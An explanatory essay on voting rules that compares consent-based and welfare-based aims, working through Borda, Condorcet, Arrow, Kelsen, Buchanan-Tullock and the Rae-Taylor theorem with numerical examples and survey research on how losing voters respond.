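# Consent or welfare: what a voting rule should maximise, and how voting rules are compared by welfare

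## Voting rules and the question of what they should maximise

A voting rule is a procedure that takes the ballots people cast and returns a winner, or sometimes a lottery over winners. National electorates, hiring committees and friends choosing a restaurant all need one. When there are only two options, most groups choose the one with more votes. With three or more, "the option most people support" can mean several things, and rules based on different meanings can produce different winners from the same voters. Social choice theory, the field that studies such procedures, owes much to an eighteenth-century argument on this point between two Frenchmen, Jean-Charles de Borda and the Marquis de Condorcet.

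People who compare voting rules also disagree about what a rule is for. Some want it to choose the outcome that most voters consent to, while others want the outcome that brings voters the greatest total benefit. An example with 100 voters can show how these aims favour different outcomes, but we first have to define some terms.

### Ballots and winners

Ballots differ in how much a voter can express. A ranked ballot records only the order in which the voter prefers the candidates. On a rated ballot, the voter gives each candidate a grade or number, so they can give two candidates the same grade or show how strongly they prefer one to another. For example, a voter who would rate three candidates 10, 9 and 0 and a voter who would rate them 10, 1 and 0 would submit the same ranking.

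Under plurality, the most widely used rule, each voter names one candidate, and the candidate with the most votes wins. The Borda count uses each voter's full ranking of the candidates. With four candidates, a first place earns three points, a second place two, a third place one and a last place none, and the highest total wins. Both are positional scoring rules, which give points for each place in a voter's ranking and elect the candidate with the most points. Plurality gives one point for first place and none for the rest. Condorcet proposed comparing the candidates two at a time instead. A candidate who beats every other in these head-to-head majority votes is the Condorcet winner and, in Condorcet's view, should win the election.

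These rules can disagree sharply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* gives an example with 21 voters and four candidates, relabelled here as P, Q, R and S:

| Number of voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 3 | P, Q, R, S |
| 5 | P, R, Q, S |
| 7 | Q, S, R, P |
| 6 | R, Q, S, P |

Plurality elects P, with 8 first places against 7 for Q and 6 for R, even though 13 of the 21 voters rank P last. On the same ballots, the Borda count elects Q, with 44 points against 38 for R, 24 for P and 20 for S. R is the Condorcet winner, beating P by 13 to 8, Q by 11 to 10 and S by 14 to 7. Borda's case for Q is that the size of each victory matters, and Q loses to R by a single vote while beating S unanimously. Condorcet's case for R is that a majority prefers R to each of the other candidates. Theorists still disagree about whether Q or R has the better claim.

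Approval voting and score voting use rated ballots. In approval voting, each voter marks any number of candidates, and the candidate with the most marks wins. The ballot has only two grades, so each voter must decide where to draw the line between acceptable and unacceptable. In score voting, also called range voting, each voter gives every candidate a number on a fixed scale, say 0 to 10, and the highest total wins. The rankings in the table above are not enough to work out the winner under either rule, because they don't show where each voter would draw the line or how far apart the voter would score the candidates.

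### Condorcet's cycle and Arrow's theorem

Condorcet himself found that head-to-head voting can fail to produce a winner. Suppose three voters rank three candidates as follows:

- Voter 1: X, then Y, then Z
- Voter 2: Y, then Z, then X
- Voter 3: Z, then X, then Y

Voters 1 and 3 prefer X to Y, voters 1 and 2 prefer Y to Z, and voters 2 and 3 prefer Z to X. Every candidate therefore loses to another by two votes to one, and the majority preferences form a cycle even though no single voter's preferences do. Using Condorcet's idea in practice requires a fallback for such cases. Black's procedure, for example, elects the Condorcet winner when there is one and otherwise uses the Borda count. The fallback may not be needed often, since *A voting theory primer for rationalists*, an introduction for lay readers, puts the frequency of cycles in natural elections at probably less than 5%.

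In 1951 the American economist Kenneth Arrow showed that the difficulty extends beyond majority voting. He proved what is now called Arrow's theorem: when there are more than two options, no method can always turn voters' rankings, whatever they are, into a group ranking without cycles and also respect unanimous preferences, give no one person the power to dictate the result, and compare any two options only by how voters rank those two.

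The last requirement, which Arrow called the independence of irrelevant alternatives, is the least intuitive, and the Borda count violates it. Suppose one voter ranks the candidates P, Q, R, S and two voters rank them Q, P, R, S. Q wins by 8 points to 7. If the first voter moves Q from second place to last, Q drops to 6 points and P wins, although no voter has changed their preference between P and Q. A voter who still thinks Q is second best could also rank Q last just to help P. Borda reportedly answered this complaint by saying that he meant his scheme for honest people.

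Arrow's theorem concerns voting rules that use only rankings. Arrow restricted the inputs to rankings because he thought it meaningless to add one voter's utility (a number for how good an outcome is for that voter) to another's. What utilities measure, and whether they can be compared between people, is still disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) explains that rules using ratings can avoid the impossibility even without comparing utilities. If an odd number of voters grade the options and the group orders the options by their median grades, the result meets all of Arrow's conditions, restated for grades. This requires voters to mean roughly the same thing by "good" or "poor". If their standards may differ widely, a similar impossibility result applies. Arrow acknowledged in a 2012 interview that grading "changes the nature of voting".

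### Properties and quantities

Arrow wrote down properties that a good procedure ought to have and asked which procedures have them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, this method is now more influential than his theorem. In *Optimal Voting*, Armstrong and Mattei (2026) describe it as judging a rule by whether it satisfies certain principles for every possible set of preferences, such as that no voter is a dictator or that a Condorcet winner always wins. They contrast it with judging a rule by how well it maximises some quantity that depends on voters' preferences, such as the sum of their utilities.

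Judging voting rules by their properties has the advantage that a proof settles whether a rule passes. But attractive properties conflict, and the proofs do not settle which to give up. For example, it sounds reasonable that a Condorcet winner should always win, and that a group of voters should never get a better result by staying at home, but Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that no rule can guarantee both with four or more candidates. Properties are also all-or-nothing, so a rule that breaks one in a million elections fails just as a rule that breaks it in half of them does. For this reason, *A voting theory primer for rationalists* favours comparing rules by how often, and how badly, they go wrong.

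Lehtinen (2015), in *A welfarist critique of social choice theory*, argues that a list of properties is a poor guide to how voting rules behave in use. Real voters sometimes vote strategically, backing a candidate who is not their favourite in order to keep out someone worse. He argues that when they do, every rule can violate any property that was supposed to distinguish it from its competitors. He instead defines the best candidate without reference to any rule, as the one with the highest sum of utility, and studies how often each rule elects that candidate. This makes it possible to compare rules, but it assumes that the sum is the right definition.

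Consent, like welfare, can be measured. In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) give each voter a utility for every option and a threshold, and a voter approves an option exactly when its utility reaches the voter's threshold. The number of approvals is then as definite a quantity as the sum of utilities. One can therefore want to maximise either, so the dispute between consent and welfare does not correspond neatly to the contrast between properties and quantities.

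### One electorate, three winners

Suppose 100 voters must choose between options A, B and C. If they fail to reach a decision, each gets a utility of 4. This no-agreement level is one natural place to set the consent threshold, the lowest utility at which a voter will accept an outcome. The numbers are invented, and we assume for now that one unit of utility means the same for everyone.

| Option | Utility to each of 55 voters | Utility to each of 45 voters | Voters who accept it | Total welfare |
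|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0 | 55 | 330 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 100 | 500 |
| C | 3 | 10 | 45 | 615 |

A wins each head-to-head vote by 55 to 45. It also wins under plurality and under the Borda count, where it gets 110 points to B's 100 and C's 90. B is the only option that all 100 voters accept, so it wins under approval voting if voters mark every option they prefer to no decision. C has the greatest total welfare, meaning the sum of all voters' utilities, so it wins under score voting if voters write their utilities on the ballot.

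Those conditions on how voters fill in their ballots matter. Suppose each voter stretches the scale so that their favourite gets 10 and their least favourite gets 0. The 45 are doing this already. The 55 now give A 10 points, B about 6.7 and C 0, and score voting elects B, with about 592 points against 550 for A and 450 for C. Strategic voting can also change the result under the Borda count. If the 45 put B first instead of C, B wins with 145 points instead of A, which they value at 0, and total welfare rises from 330 to 500. Lehtinen argues from his own models that strategic voting usually does good through this kind of effect, since it lets people who care a great deal express that on a ballot that records only order. The gain is not guaranteed here, because the 55 can reply by ranking B last, and then A wins again.

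A majority can prefer an option with less total welfare, which *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo* (2024) treats as evident. A majority vote counts how many voters prefer each option, while the welfare standard adds up how much they prefer it. Between A and C, 55 voters prefer one option by 3 units each and 45 prefer the other by 10 units each, so the majority's choice yields 285 fewer units of total welfare.

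The contrast between A and B is much older. *Choosing by means of approval-preferential voting* (Camps, Mora and Saumell, 2014) cites an example from Condorcet's last writings on elections. Five voters put candidate *a* first and four put candidate *b* first, but all nine put *c* second and consider *c* worthy of the office. Condorcet had come to believe that it is generally more important to be sure of electing someone worthy than to have a small chance of electing the worthiest. He was therefore willing to pass over *a*, even though a majority thought *a* the worthiest and *a* is what we now call the Condorcet winner. The example contains no utilities, so nothing in it corresponds to C.

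### The dispute in a 2019 exchange

The case for B and the case for C both came up in a brief 2019 discussion on LessWrong, an online forum. A post there included the researcher Mahendra Prasad's summary of his paper *A Re-Interpretation of the Normative Foundations of Majority Rule* (2019). Prasad wrote that since the 1950s theorists have taken majority rule to mean majority preference in head-to-head comparisons, and that Condorcet's cycle then makes the idea of a best candidate meaningless. He proposed reading majority rule as the consent of the majority, with approval voting as an example, and argued that on this reading the standard defences of majority rule between two options extend to many options. He did not insist on approval voting. His main conclusion was that majority rule has more than one possible interpretation, and that theorists should explore the others.

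A commenter rejected the claim about the cycle, arguing that the best candidate is the one with the greatest total utility across all voters, and that judging voting methods by this measure gives "very interesting results". A line of research takes this approach, simulating elections and recording how much welfare each rule produces.

If utilities can be added at all, the commenter is right on this narrow point. A cycle among majorities shows that head-to-head votes cannot always identify a best candidate, but there may still be one. Whatever utilities the three voters in Condorcet's example have, the totals for X, Y and Z can be ranked from highest to lowest, perhaps with ties. Approval totals can be ranked in the same way, so Prasad's proposal also avoids the paradox, and the paradox gives no reason to choose between his proposal and the commenter's.

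In the example with 100 voters, majority consent alone does not single out B, because 55 voters also accept A. B wins if the aim is for as many people as possible to consent. Moving from B to C would raise welfare by 5 units for each of 45 voters (225 in total) and lower it by 2 units for each of the other 55 (110 in total). Total welfare would rise by 115, but 55 people would get an outcome they like less than no decision.

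## The case for consent as the goal

The 55 voters who would lose by a move from B to C have a complaint that adding up utilities does not address. People who want voting to maximise consent treat such complaints as basic. But a voter can consent to one thing and not to another. Members of a housing cooperative who joined freely and think its voting rule fair have consented to being governed by the cooperative and to its procedure, but they may still reject a particular outcome, such as a decision to sell the garden. The philosophers who tied government to consent did not all mean the same kind of consent.

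### Joining, procedure and outcome

In the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), the English philosopher John Locke requires consent mainly when people join a political society. He argues that nobody can become subject to political power "without his own consent", so a political society begins only when each member agrees to form it. Joining obliges each member to submit to the majority, because an agreement that left everyone as free as before would be no agreement at all. Locke does not require members to consent again to each decision. He thought the consent of every individual was "next to impossible" to obtain, since illness and business keep people away from the assembly and those who attend have different opinions and interests.

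Locke lets the founders agree to require more than a majority. He treats the majority as the default because, he argues, a single body has to move where the greater force carries it. *John Locke's Argument for Majority Rule*, a blog commentary on these sections, objects that this shows only that some procedure must bind everyone, not that the procedure must be majority rule. The argument is weaker still with three or more options, because there may be no majority for any of them and nothing in the argument favours plurality over the Borda count or approval voting.

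Jean-Jacques Rousseau, in *Voting*, a chapter of *The Social Contract* (1762), also requires unanimity only for the founding agreement. Anyone who opposes it stays outside it, and once the state exists, "residence constitutes consent". He goes further than Locke by claiming that citizens consent even to the laws they voted against. In his view, citizens voting on a law judge whether it fits the general will, the will they share as members of one community, rather than whether they like it. Those who lose the vote were therefore mistaken about what they themselves really will. Rousseau adds that this holds only while the majority still expresses the general will.

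The Austrian legal theorist Hans Kelsen rejected this last step. Lagerspetz reconstructs his objection in *Kelsen on Democracy and Majority Decision*. If the vote revealed the right answer, anyone who kept opposing the decision would be unreasonable, yet democracies depend on people who keep opposing decisions after a vote. A person can think that the government should carry out a policy because it won the vote and still think that the policy is wrong. Such a person consents to the procedure but not to the outcome, a possibility that Rousseau's account excludes.

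Kelsen set out his own view in the essay *On the Essence and Value of Democracy* (1929), published in English in Jacobson and Schlink's *Weimar*. He doubted that consent to joining has much to do with real states, since hardly anyone helps to found one and people are born into an existing legal order. Even citizens who vote with the majority are free only while they agree with the result, because the law still applies to them if they change their minds. Kelsen concluded that complete freedom under law is impossible, and that the aim should be that "as many people as possible shall be free", meaning that as few as possible should live under laws that go against their will. This is consent to outcomes, and unlike the other two kinds it gives a voting rule a number to maximise, the number of people whose will agrees with the law.

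Consent to joining a group cannot help anyone choose a voting rule, because people could join a group that used any rule. Consent to a procedure can help if researchers ask people which procedures they find acceptable, as some experimenters have. But the closest measure to Kelsen's idea is the column in the 100-voter example that counts how many voters accept each option.

### Accepting an outcome and preferring it

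Kelsen was thinking of votes for or against a law. In such a vote, those who prefer the law to the existing situation also accept the law, if the existing situation sets their consent threshold. With more options, voters can accept an option that isn't their favourite. The 55 voters in the example prefer A to B but accept both. The other 45 prefer B to A and accept only B. We find a voter's preferences by comparing the options with one another, and what the voter accepts by comparing each option with their threshold.

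The American philosopher A. John Simmons illustrates the difference between preference and consent with a group of condemned prisoners. The state lets them choose between a firing squad and a lethal injection, and they all vote for the firing squad. Their preference is unanimous, but it would be absurd to conclude that they consent to being shot. Conversely, in the 100-voter example, every voter consents to B although it is nobody's favourite.

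A voter's threshold can also differ from the no-agreement level. A worker may turn down an insultingly low pay offer even though it is better than having no job. Dong and colleagues simply give each voter a threshold, which is enough for counting approvals, but a philosopher who wants consent to justify an outcome has to explain why the threshold is where it is.

### Legitimacy, and whether anyone has consented

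The usual reason for wanting consent is legitimacy, the right to make decisions that other people have a duty to respect. Doing people good does not by itself give anyone this right. A neighbour who would spend your savings more wisely than you may not take them unless you agree. In the same way, the 55 can object to the argument for C because they never agreed to lose so that others could gain more. Nobody can make this complaint if the group chooses B.

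David Hume objected in *Of the Original Contract* (1748) that almost nobody has agreed to live under their government. He argued that nearly all governments began in conquest or usurpation. Locke had anticipated the historical part of this objection. He argued that the lack of evidence for founding agreements proves little because governments are older than written records, and he offered Rome and Venice as cases where free people did unite. He also wrote that an argument from what has happened to what ought to happen has "no great force".

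For everyone born after the founding, Locke relied on tacit consent, which people give by their conduct rather than in words. According to Justice Harvard's *Lecture 8*, Locke held that by choosing to live in a society we agree to obey the tax laws its majority passes. Hume compared this to claiming that a man who was carried aboard a ship asleep consents to the captain's authority by staying, though he can leave only by jumping into the sea. He argued that a poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives from one day's wages to the next has no real choice about leaving the country. Rousseau partly conceded the point in a footnote, where he wrote that residence shows consent only in a free state, since elsewhere family, property, violence or the lack of a refuge may keep people where they are.

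Simmons took the argument further in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979). He accepts that silence can sometimes count as consent, as when the chair of a meeting proposes a new date and asks for objections. But the people concerned must know that the situation calls for a decision, and they need time to object, an easy way to do so, and no great penalty if they do. Living in one's own country meets hardly any of these conditions. Simmons thinks that real consent would create obligations, but that most citizens have never given it.

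Voting is weak evidence of consent, though it seems better than residence because citizens do it on purpose. Many voters are in a milder version of the prisoners' position and vote for a candidate they dislike to keep out one they dislike more. The state also applies its laws equally to people who don't vote, so voters could not have avoided those laws by staying at home.

A defender of consent could reply that better ballots would help. If voters could mark every option they were willing to accept, and the group really would make no decision when too few people accepted any option, a mark would be much closer to agreement than a plurality vote is. Another reply follows Kelsen, who granted that people do not choose their state but still thought it better for more of them to live under laws they want. Hume's argument does not apply to this position. But someone who takes it gives up the idea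 that citizens bound themselves by agreeing, which was what made consent a source of legitimacy.

Kelsen's version also has trouble with how people come to accept the law. Lagerspetz points out that if freedom is a match between the law and one's will, slaves can become free by training themselves to want nothing more, and a kindly despot's subjects are free whenever the despot orders only what they already want. Kelsen sometimes adds that free people must also have taken part in making the law. That would rule out both cases, but Lagerspetz finds it unclear from the texts whether Kelsen valued taking part for itself or only because it makes a match more likely. Any count of acceptances has the same problem, since it counts a resigned voter the same as a satisfied one.

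How bad it would be to refuse matters for a similar reason. Suppose that in the example a failure to decide would leave everyone with −1 instead of 4. All 100 voters would now accept any of A, B and C, although A still gives 45 of them nothing, and counting acceptances would no longer favour B. Anyone who can make refusal worse can therefore increase consent without improving any outcome. The threshold could be set differently, for example at what each person is fairly entitled to, but then the argument would rest on a theory of fairness, and people's actual willingness to accept an outcome would matter less.

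### Minorities and people who might leave

Consent also appeals to people who worry about minorities, because each of the 45 voters who refuse A counts against it, while a majority vote can override them.

The protection is limited, however, because counting acceptances does not measure how much each person has at stake. Suppose 90 voters accept a proposal that takes away the liberty of the other ten, while 89 accept a proposal that mildly inconveniences the other eleven. The first proposal does better by this count. The count also does not show whether the same people keep losing. If 100 people take ten decisions and 90 accept each one, the total is 900 acceptances whether everyone loses once or the same ten people lose every time. Lagerspetz defends Kelsen against several critics but regards such permanent minorities as a serious problem for Kelsen.

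Defenders of consent usually reply by asking for more than a simple count. They can put some rights beyond the reach of any vote, or require wider agreement when more is at stake. Rousseau recommended that the more serious a question is, the closer the vote should come to unanimity. Giving everyone a veto would protect the ten completely, but it would prevent the group from taking many decisions. Each of these replies does more for minorities than maximising acceptances does, but each gives up the goal of getting as many people as possible to accept the outcome, since some people's refusals now count for more than others'.

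A more practical argument is that people who accept an outcome have less reason to resist it or to leave. Under C, the 55 would gain by blocking the decision, while under B nobody would. But this assumes that people who break away get the no-agreement level of 4. If the 55 could secede and adopt A, they would get 6 each, and the 45 could adopt C and get 10 each. Both groups would then do better apart than together under B. For a group that can secede, the relevant threshold is what its members could get on their own.

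The threat of secession gives the most power to people with the best alternatives, who don't always have the best claims. If the law bound only those who accepted each outcome, nobody could rely on it. Kelsen observed that a principle of continuing unanimous consent would let anyone leave the community at any time, which he saw as an "insoluble conflict" between individual freedom and social order. He settled for reducing the number of people who live under laws against their will, which still leaves some people with a reason to leave.

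A supporter of total welfare can also care about stability, because civil conflict makes people worse off. If the 55 responded to C with a boycott that cost every voter 2 units, C's total would drop from 615 to 415, below B's 500. So the argument from resistance gives a reason to pay attention to consent, but it does not show that consent matters for its own sake.

### Counting without comparing utilities

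The technical advantage of consent is that nobody has to compare one person's utility with another's. To decide whether to accept B, a voter compares B only with that voter's own threshold. The total of acceptances therefore stays the same if we measure some voters' utilities on a different scale. Suppose we had measured the 55 on a scale with units one third the size, so that all their numbers triple:

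| Option | Utility to each of 55 voters | Utility to each of 45 voters | Voters who accept it | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 | 0 | 55 | 990 |
| B | 15 | 5 | 100 | 1,050 |
| C | 9 | 10 | 45 | 945 |

The threshold of the 55 also triples, from 4 to 12, so they still accept the same options. But B now has the greatest total welfare instead of C. Unless we have a way to tell which scale is right, we have to identify the best option by the number of acceptances rather than by total welfare.

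Kelsen avoided totals for a similar reason. In the essays that Jacobson and Schlink collected, he denies that anyone can measure or add human wills, and he mocks the idea that a judge could weigh interests "like butter". He thought a majority should win because that leaves fewer people subject to a law they oppose, not because more votes weigh more.

Counting people still involves a judgement about how they compare. Someone who prefers an outcome with 60 acceptances to one with 59 is treating every refusal as equally important, whether the person refusing would lose a house or a parking space. Kelsen defended counting people equally on the moral ground that no one person is worth more than another, so each person's freedom should count the same. That is a respectable reason, but a welfare maximiser could give the same one for weighting each person's utility equally. The welfare maximiser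 must also find a common scale for the utilities.

### How losing voters respond

Political scientists have long studied losers' consent, which is people's acceptance of elections that go against them. *Winners' Restraint or Affective Majoritarianism?* (Tomic, Ferrer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as accepting the result, recognising the winners' right to carry out their policies, and obeying those policies. A person can do this while disliking the outcome intensely, so losers' consent is mostly consent to the procedure.

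Much of the research has instead measured how satisfied people are with the way democracy works in their country. The largest collection of such data is in Dawson (2026), *The development of the winner-loser gap*, which assembled 1.24 million survey responses from 92 democracies between 1995 and 2024. Winners were respondents whose party or candidate ended up in government. Dawson put satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 100 and estimated the gap between winners and losers for each year, controlling for country, age, gender and education. The gap almost doubled over the period, from 5.5 to 10.3 points. On average, winners' satisfaction stayed fairly stable, while losers became less satisfied and increasingly resembled people who had not voted.

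Dawson attributes about 27% of the growth to the decline of democratic institutions within countries, with a 95% confidence interval from 15% to 47%. The proposed explanation is that people lose more when their side is defeated if courts, civil liberties and other limits on government are weaker. Growing political polarisation had no clear effect of its own. These estimates come from trends that moved together, so they cannot rule out other causes. Countries also varied widely. The change in the United Kingdom was mostly among losers, who became less satisfied, and in Poland mostly among winners, who became more satisfied, while in the United States both groups became less satisfied. Still, the pattern fits the idea that people accept defeat more easily when it leaves their basic interests safe.

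People can be dissatisfied with democracy without refusing consent, as Tomic and colleagues found in surveys taken after 35 elections in 30 countries between 2016 and 2021. On a five-point scale, winners were 0.33 points more satisfied with democracy than losers, or 0.19 points after adjusting for the size of the party each person had voted for. The surveys also asked whether the will of the majority should prevail even over the rights of minorities, and whether it is good to have a strong leader who bends the rules to get things done. Winners agreed with both statements slightly more than losers did, but these gaps were about a third as large as the gap in satisfaction. The satisfaction gap grew to about half a point among people most hostile to other parties, while the other two gaps did not grow with hostility.

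The researchers also studied two elections in which respondents became winners or losers while a survey was under way. In New Zealand in 2017, an unexpected coalition turned some apparent winners into losers and some apparent losers into winners. In Chile in 2021, Gabriel Boric won a close presidential run-off in the middle of the fieldwork. In both cases, winning or losing had only small effects on support for democratic norms. The results offer hope that losers will respect a procedure, although agreeing with a general statement in a survey is easier than obeying a law one hates.

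Even the gap in satisfaction may be due less to losing than it seems. People who vote for governing parties differ in many ways from people who don't, and may have been more satisfied to begin with. To address this, *Reassessing the winner-loser gap in satisfaction with democracy* (Daoust, Nemčok and colleagues, 2024) compares people interviewed just before and just after they learned which parties would form a government in the Netherlands, Norway and Iceland. The effect of winning or losing was statistically indistinguishable from zero. All three countries have proportional representation and are usually governed by coalitions, which may soften defeat, so the effect could be larger where one party governs alone.

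How voters respond to losing also seems to depend on who they are and who wins. *Losers' dissent* (2025) reports that the more populist voters are, the more losing lowers their satisfaction with democracy. In a survey experiment in Austria before the 2024 election, the prospect of a win by the party respondents most disliked increased their support for undemocratic behaviour, mainly because they feared that the winner would break democratic norms itself. Losers who expect to keep their rights and have another chance at the next election have a reason to accept defeat that these respondents lacked.

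Remcho, in *Determinants of Citizens' Acceptance of Salient Policy Decisions*, observes that studies of losers' consent have mostly dealt with elections and much less with whether citizens accept particular policies. The surveys above do not test whether losers would accept a result more willingly if the voting rule were designed to choose the option that the most voters accept.

### Experiments on elections and ballots

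Experiments can change the voting procedure while keeping other things the same. In an online experiment, Apffelstaedt and Freundt (2020), in *Corrupted Votes and Rule Compliance*, had participants elect a rule for distributing income by majority vote and then decide whether to follow it. In some groups, the experimenters introduced vote buying or took away some people's votes. These participants were less willing to comply with the elected rule, by about as much as when the experimenters imposed a rule without an election. This is stronger evidence than an opinion survey because it concerns what people did with money. It suggests that electing a rule makes people more willing to follow it when they think the election was fair, but may not when they think it was corrupt.

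A 2021 experiment run from ETH Zurich compared ballots more directly. Its 120 participants, whose average age was 25, answered the same questions with four ballots:

- choosing one option
- marking each option as approved, neutral or disapproved
- scoring each option from 0 to 4
- ranking the options under a version of the Borda count

Participants voted on their favourite colours and on four disputed questions about COVID-19, such as lockdowns and vaccination. They then rated each ballot from 0 to 4 on whether they would comply with the result and accept it as fair and as reflecting their own and others' opinions.

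Participants gave all four ballots a median rating of 3 for the questions on colours. For the COVID-19 questions, the single-choice ballot's median fell to 1 while the other three stayed at 3. Participants rated scoring above single choice in both settings. Approval is the closest of the four to asking what people consent to, but its ratings on the COVID-19 questions did not differ significantly from those for single choice, despite its higher median. Participants with consistent preferences across the ballots rated scoring and ranking higher than other participants did, so people who are unsure what they want may find detailed ballots less appealing.

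Everyone in the experiment used the ballots in the same order, from simplest to most complex, which may have affected their ratings. The participants were young and few, and they rated only ways of filling in a ballot, not ways of counting it. The researchers did not test whether people liked a ballot more when it gave them the result they wanted. They also asked about compliance, fairness and representation in a single question, so it is impossible to tell which of these a low rating reflected. *Exploring legitimacy in a municipal budget decision in Switzerland* (Fricker, Wellings and Zai, 2024) offers some support for using a single question. Drawing on four Swiss studies, it found that citizens tend to judge the different aspects of legitimacy together in routine budget decisions with traditional voting.

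Whether people accept a procedure can depend partly on how its results treat others, not only on what they gain themselves. In another laboratory experiment, participants voted under two electoral rules and then chose which to use for further elections. When one rule had distributed the payoffs more fairly, participants' choices partly followed the egalitarian values they held outside the laboratory.

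## Two options: unanimity, majority rule and the number of people who get their way

Many group decisions are a vote for or against a single proposal. If the proposal fails, the status quo continues and each voter gets their no-agreement level. With the consent threshold at that level, accepting the proposal and preferring it to the status quo are nearly the same. Choosing a voting rule then mostly means choosing how many votes a proposal needs. If consent is what justifies an outcome, the obvious choice is unanimity.

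### Wicksell's case for unanimity

The Swedish economist Knut Wicksell proposed unanimity for public spending in an 1896 essay on just taxation. He thought it "a blatant injustice" to force people to pay for something that does not further their interests (quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day*, 2017). According to Thomas (2023), in *Knut Wicksell*, he wanted taxes to be fair in the same way as voluntary exchange, where nobody pays more for a thing than they believe it is worth.

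Hardly any project suits everyone, so to make unanimity workable, Wicksell proposed voting on the spending and the taxes together. The group could then adjust the taxes until everyone gained. Suppose a bridge costs 300 and is worth 200, 100 and 60 to three households. If each paid 100, the third would lose 40 and vote no. But taxes of 165, 85 and 50 would also cover the cost, and would leave the households better off by 35, 15 and 10. If the bridge cost 400, more than the 360 it is worth to them together, no division of the cost could win all three votes. Wicksell concluded that failure to find an acceptable division was the only possible proof that a project was not worth its cost.

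With payments like these, a project can win unanimous consent exactly when the total people would pay for it exceeds its cost. Payments could also settle the choice between B and C in the example with 100 voters, if people could hand over utility as they hand over money. If each of the 45 voters who favour C gave up 3 units and the other 55 shared them equally, the 45 would have 7 units each under C instead of 5 under B, and the 55 would have about 5.45 instead of 5. Everyone would then prefer C. But many benefits cannot be handed over, and a total measured in money gives more weight to a rich household's wishes than to a poor one's.

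Wicksell knew that the fairness of a bargain depends on what people bring to it. Thomas notes that he favoured confiscatory inheritance taxes to make opportunities more equal, and that he worried about minorities using a veto to obstruct. An encyclopedia entry, *Wicksell, Knut (1851-1926)*, reports that he later relaxed the requirement from unanimity to three quarters or seven eighths of the votes. He expected people to stop opposing many useful public institutions once they were sure of never paying a larger share than they had accepted, so he did not think his rule would shrink the state.

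### The cost of being outvoted and the cost of agreeing

In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the American economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock developed Wicksell's idea into a general theory of voting thresholds. They asked what share of the votes a rational person would want a group to require if that person did not yet know which proposals would come up. Their answer, in the chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, weighs two kinds of cost.

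One cost is what you can expect to lose from decisions that other people impose on you. It is highest when any single member can act for the whole group. Buchanan and Tullock imagine a town where any resident can order repairs to their own street at the taxpayers' expense. Each resident gets most of the benefit of the repairs they order but pays only a small part of the cost, so the town spends too much on streets. The expected cost falls as more people have to agree, and under unanimity it is zero because you can veto anything that would harm you.

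The other is the cost of reaching agreement, which rises with the number of people who have to agree. It rises slowly at first, because if one person demands too much, the others can turn to someone else. When nearly everyone must agree, they can no longer do this, and each voter can hold out for the whole benefit of the deal. Buchanan and Tullock thought that a small group might reach unanimity fairly easily, but that in a large group the cost might approach infinity, once we include the bargains people fail to strike.

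If *k* members must agree, call these two costs *C*(*k*) and *D*(*k*). The best threshold is the *k* that minimises *C*(*k*) + *D*(*k*). With invented figures for a group of 100, the calculation might look like this:

| Votes required | Expected cost of decisions imposed on you | Cost of reaching agreement | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 51 | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| 67 | 24 | 18 | 42 |
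| 80 | 12 | 36 | 48 |
| 100 | 0 | 200 | 200 |

Of these thresholds, 67 is the best. If decisions could do three times as much damage, the sums would be 300, 130, 90, 72 and 200, and the best threshold would be 80. Buchanan and Tullock therefore expected people to want larger majorities for decisions that could take away their property or other rights than for routine business.

Nothing in the model favours a simple majority. It would be special only if one of the two costs changed abruptly at the halfway point, and Buchanan and Tullock saw no reason to expect that. They thought a threshold of 51% was hardly better than one of 49%. But a threshold below half differs in at least one important way, because a group could then pass a proposal and its repeal at the same meeting.

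In the next chapter, *The Rule of Unanimity*, Buchanan and Tullock still treat unanimity as the ideal and majority rule as one practical expedient among many. They reconcile these views by separating the choice of a rule from the decisions made under it. Everyone might agree to a rule that lets a majority outvote them, because the alternative is endless bargaining. The Monkey Cage's *James Buchanan was committed to basic democratic values* (2017) defends Buchanan by stressing that he did not think people would choose unanimity for everyday political decisions.

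This argument turns consent into a calculation of expected cost. A taxpayer who has to fund a project they oppose has not consented to the project, but at most to the voting rule, because they expected it to have a lower cost for them than other rules over many decisions. Buchanan and Tullock say this calculation doesn't require comparing one person's utility with another's, since each person only weighs their own gains from winning against their own losses from being outvoted. But they also assume that people don't know which side they will be on. If you are equally likely to end up in anyone's position, your expected cost is the average of everyone's costs, so the rule that minimises it also minimises the total, which is close to maximising welfare.

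How close depends on how uncertain people are. Buchanan and Tullock accept that their analysis has little relevance to a society split into fixed groups where one group already dominates. Members of that group know they will be on the winning side, so they have no reason to agree to a rule that protects the losers.

### The Rae-Taylor theorem

Voters can lose when a group rejects a proposal they support or passes one they oppose. Buchanan and Tullock counted the loss of rejected proposals as part of the cost of reaching agreement. The American political scientist Douglas Rae instead treated both kinds of loss as equal and ignored the cost of bargaining. He asked which threshold gives a member the best chance of getting their way, meaning that the group accepts a proposal they support or rejects one they oppose. Rae argued that it is a simple majority, and Michael Taylor proved this in 1969.

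Their theorem assumes that members don't know how they will vote on future proposals, that each is equally likely to support a proposal, and that they vote independently. Suppose *Y* members vote yes and *N* vote no. If the group accepts the proposal, *Y* people get their way, and if it rejects the proposal, *N* people do. Majority rule always chooses the outcome that satisfies the larger number, so no other rule can satisfy more people on any vote, or on average. Since all the members are in the same position, each one's chance of getting their way is this average number of satisfied people divided by the size of the group, so majority rule makes that chance as high as possible.

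In a group of five voters, each equally likely to say yes or no, your vote decides the result under majority rule if the other four split two against two. This happens in 6 of 16 cases, or 37.5% of the time, and you then get your way. Otherwise the others settle the result, and you agree with it half the time. Your chance of getting your way is therefore 0.375 + 0.3125 = 0.6875. Under unanimity, your vote decides the result only if the other four all say yes, which happens in 1 of 16 cases. Your chance is then 0.0625 + 0.46875 = 0.53125, hardly better than if the group ignored you and tossed a coin. With a four-fifths requirement, it is 0.625.

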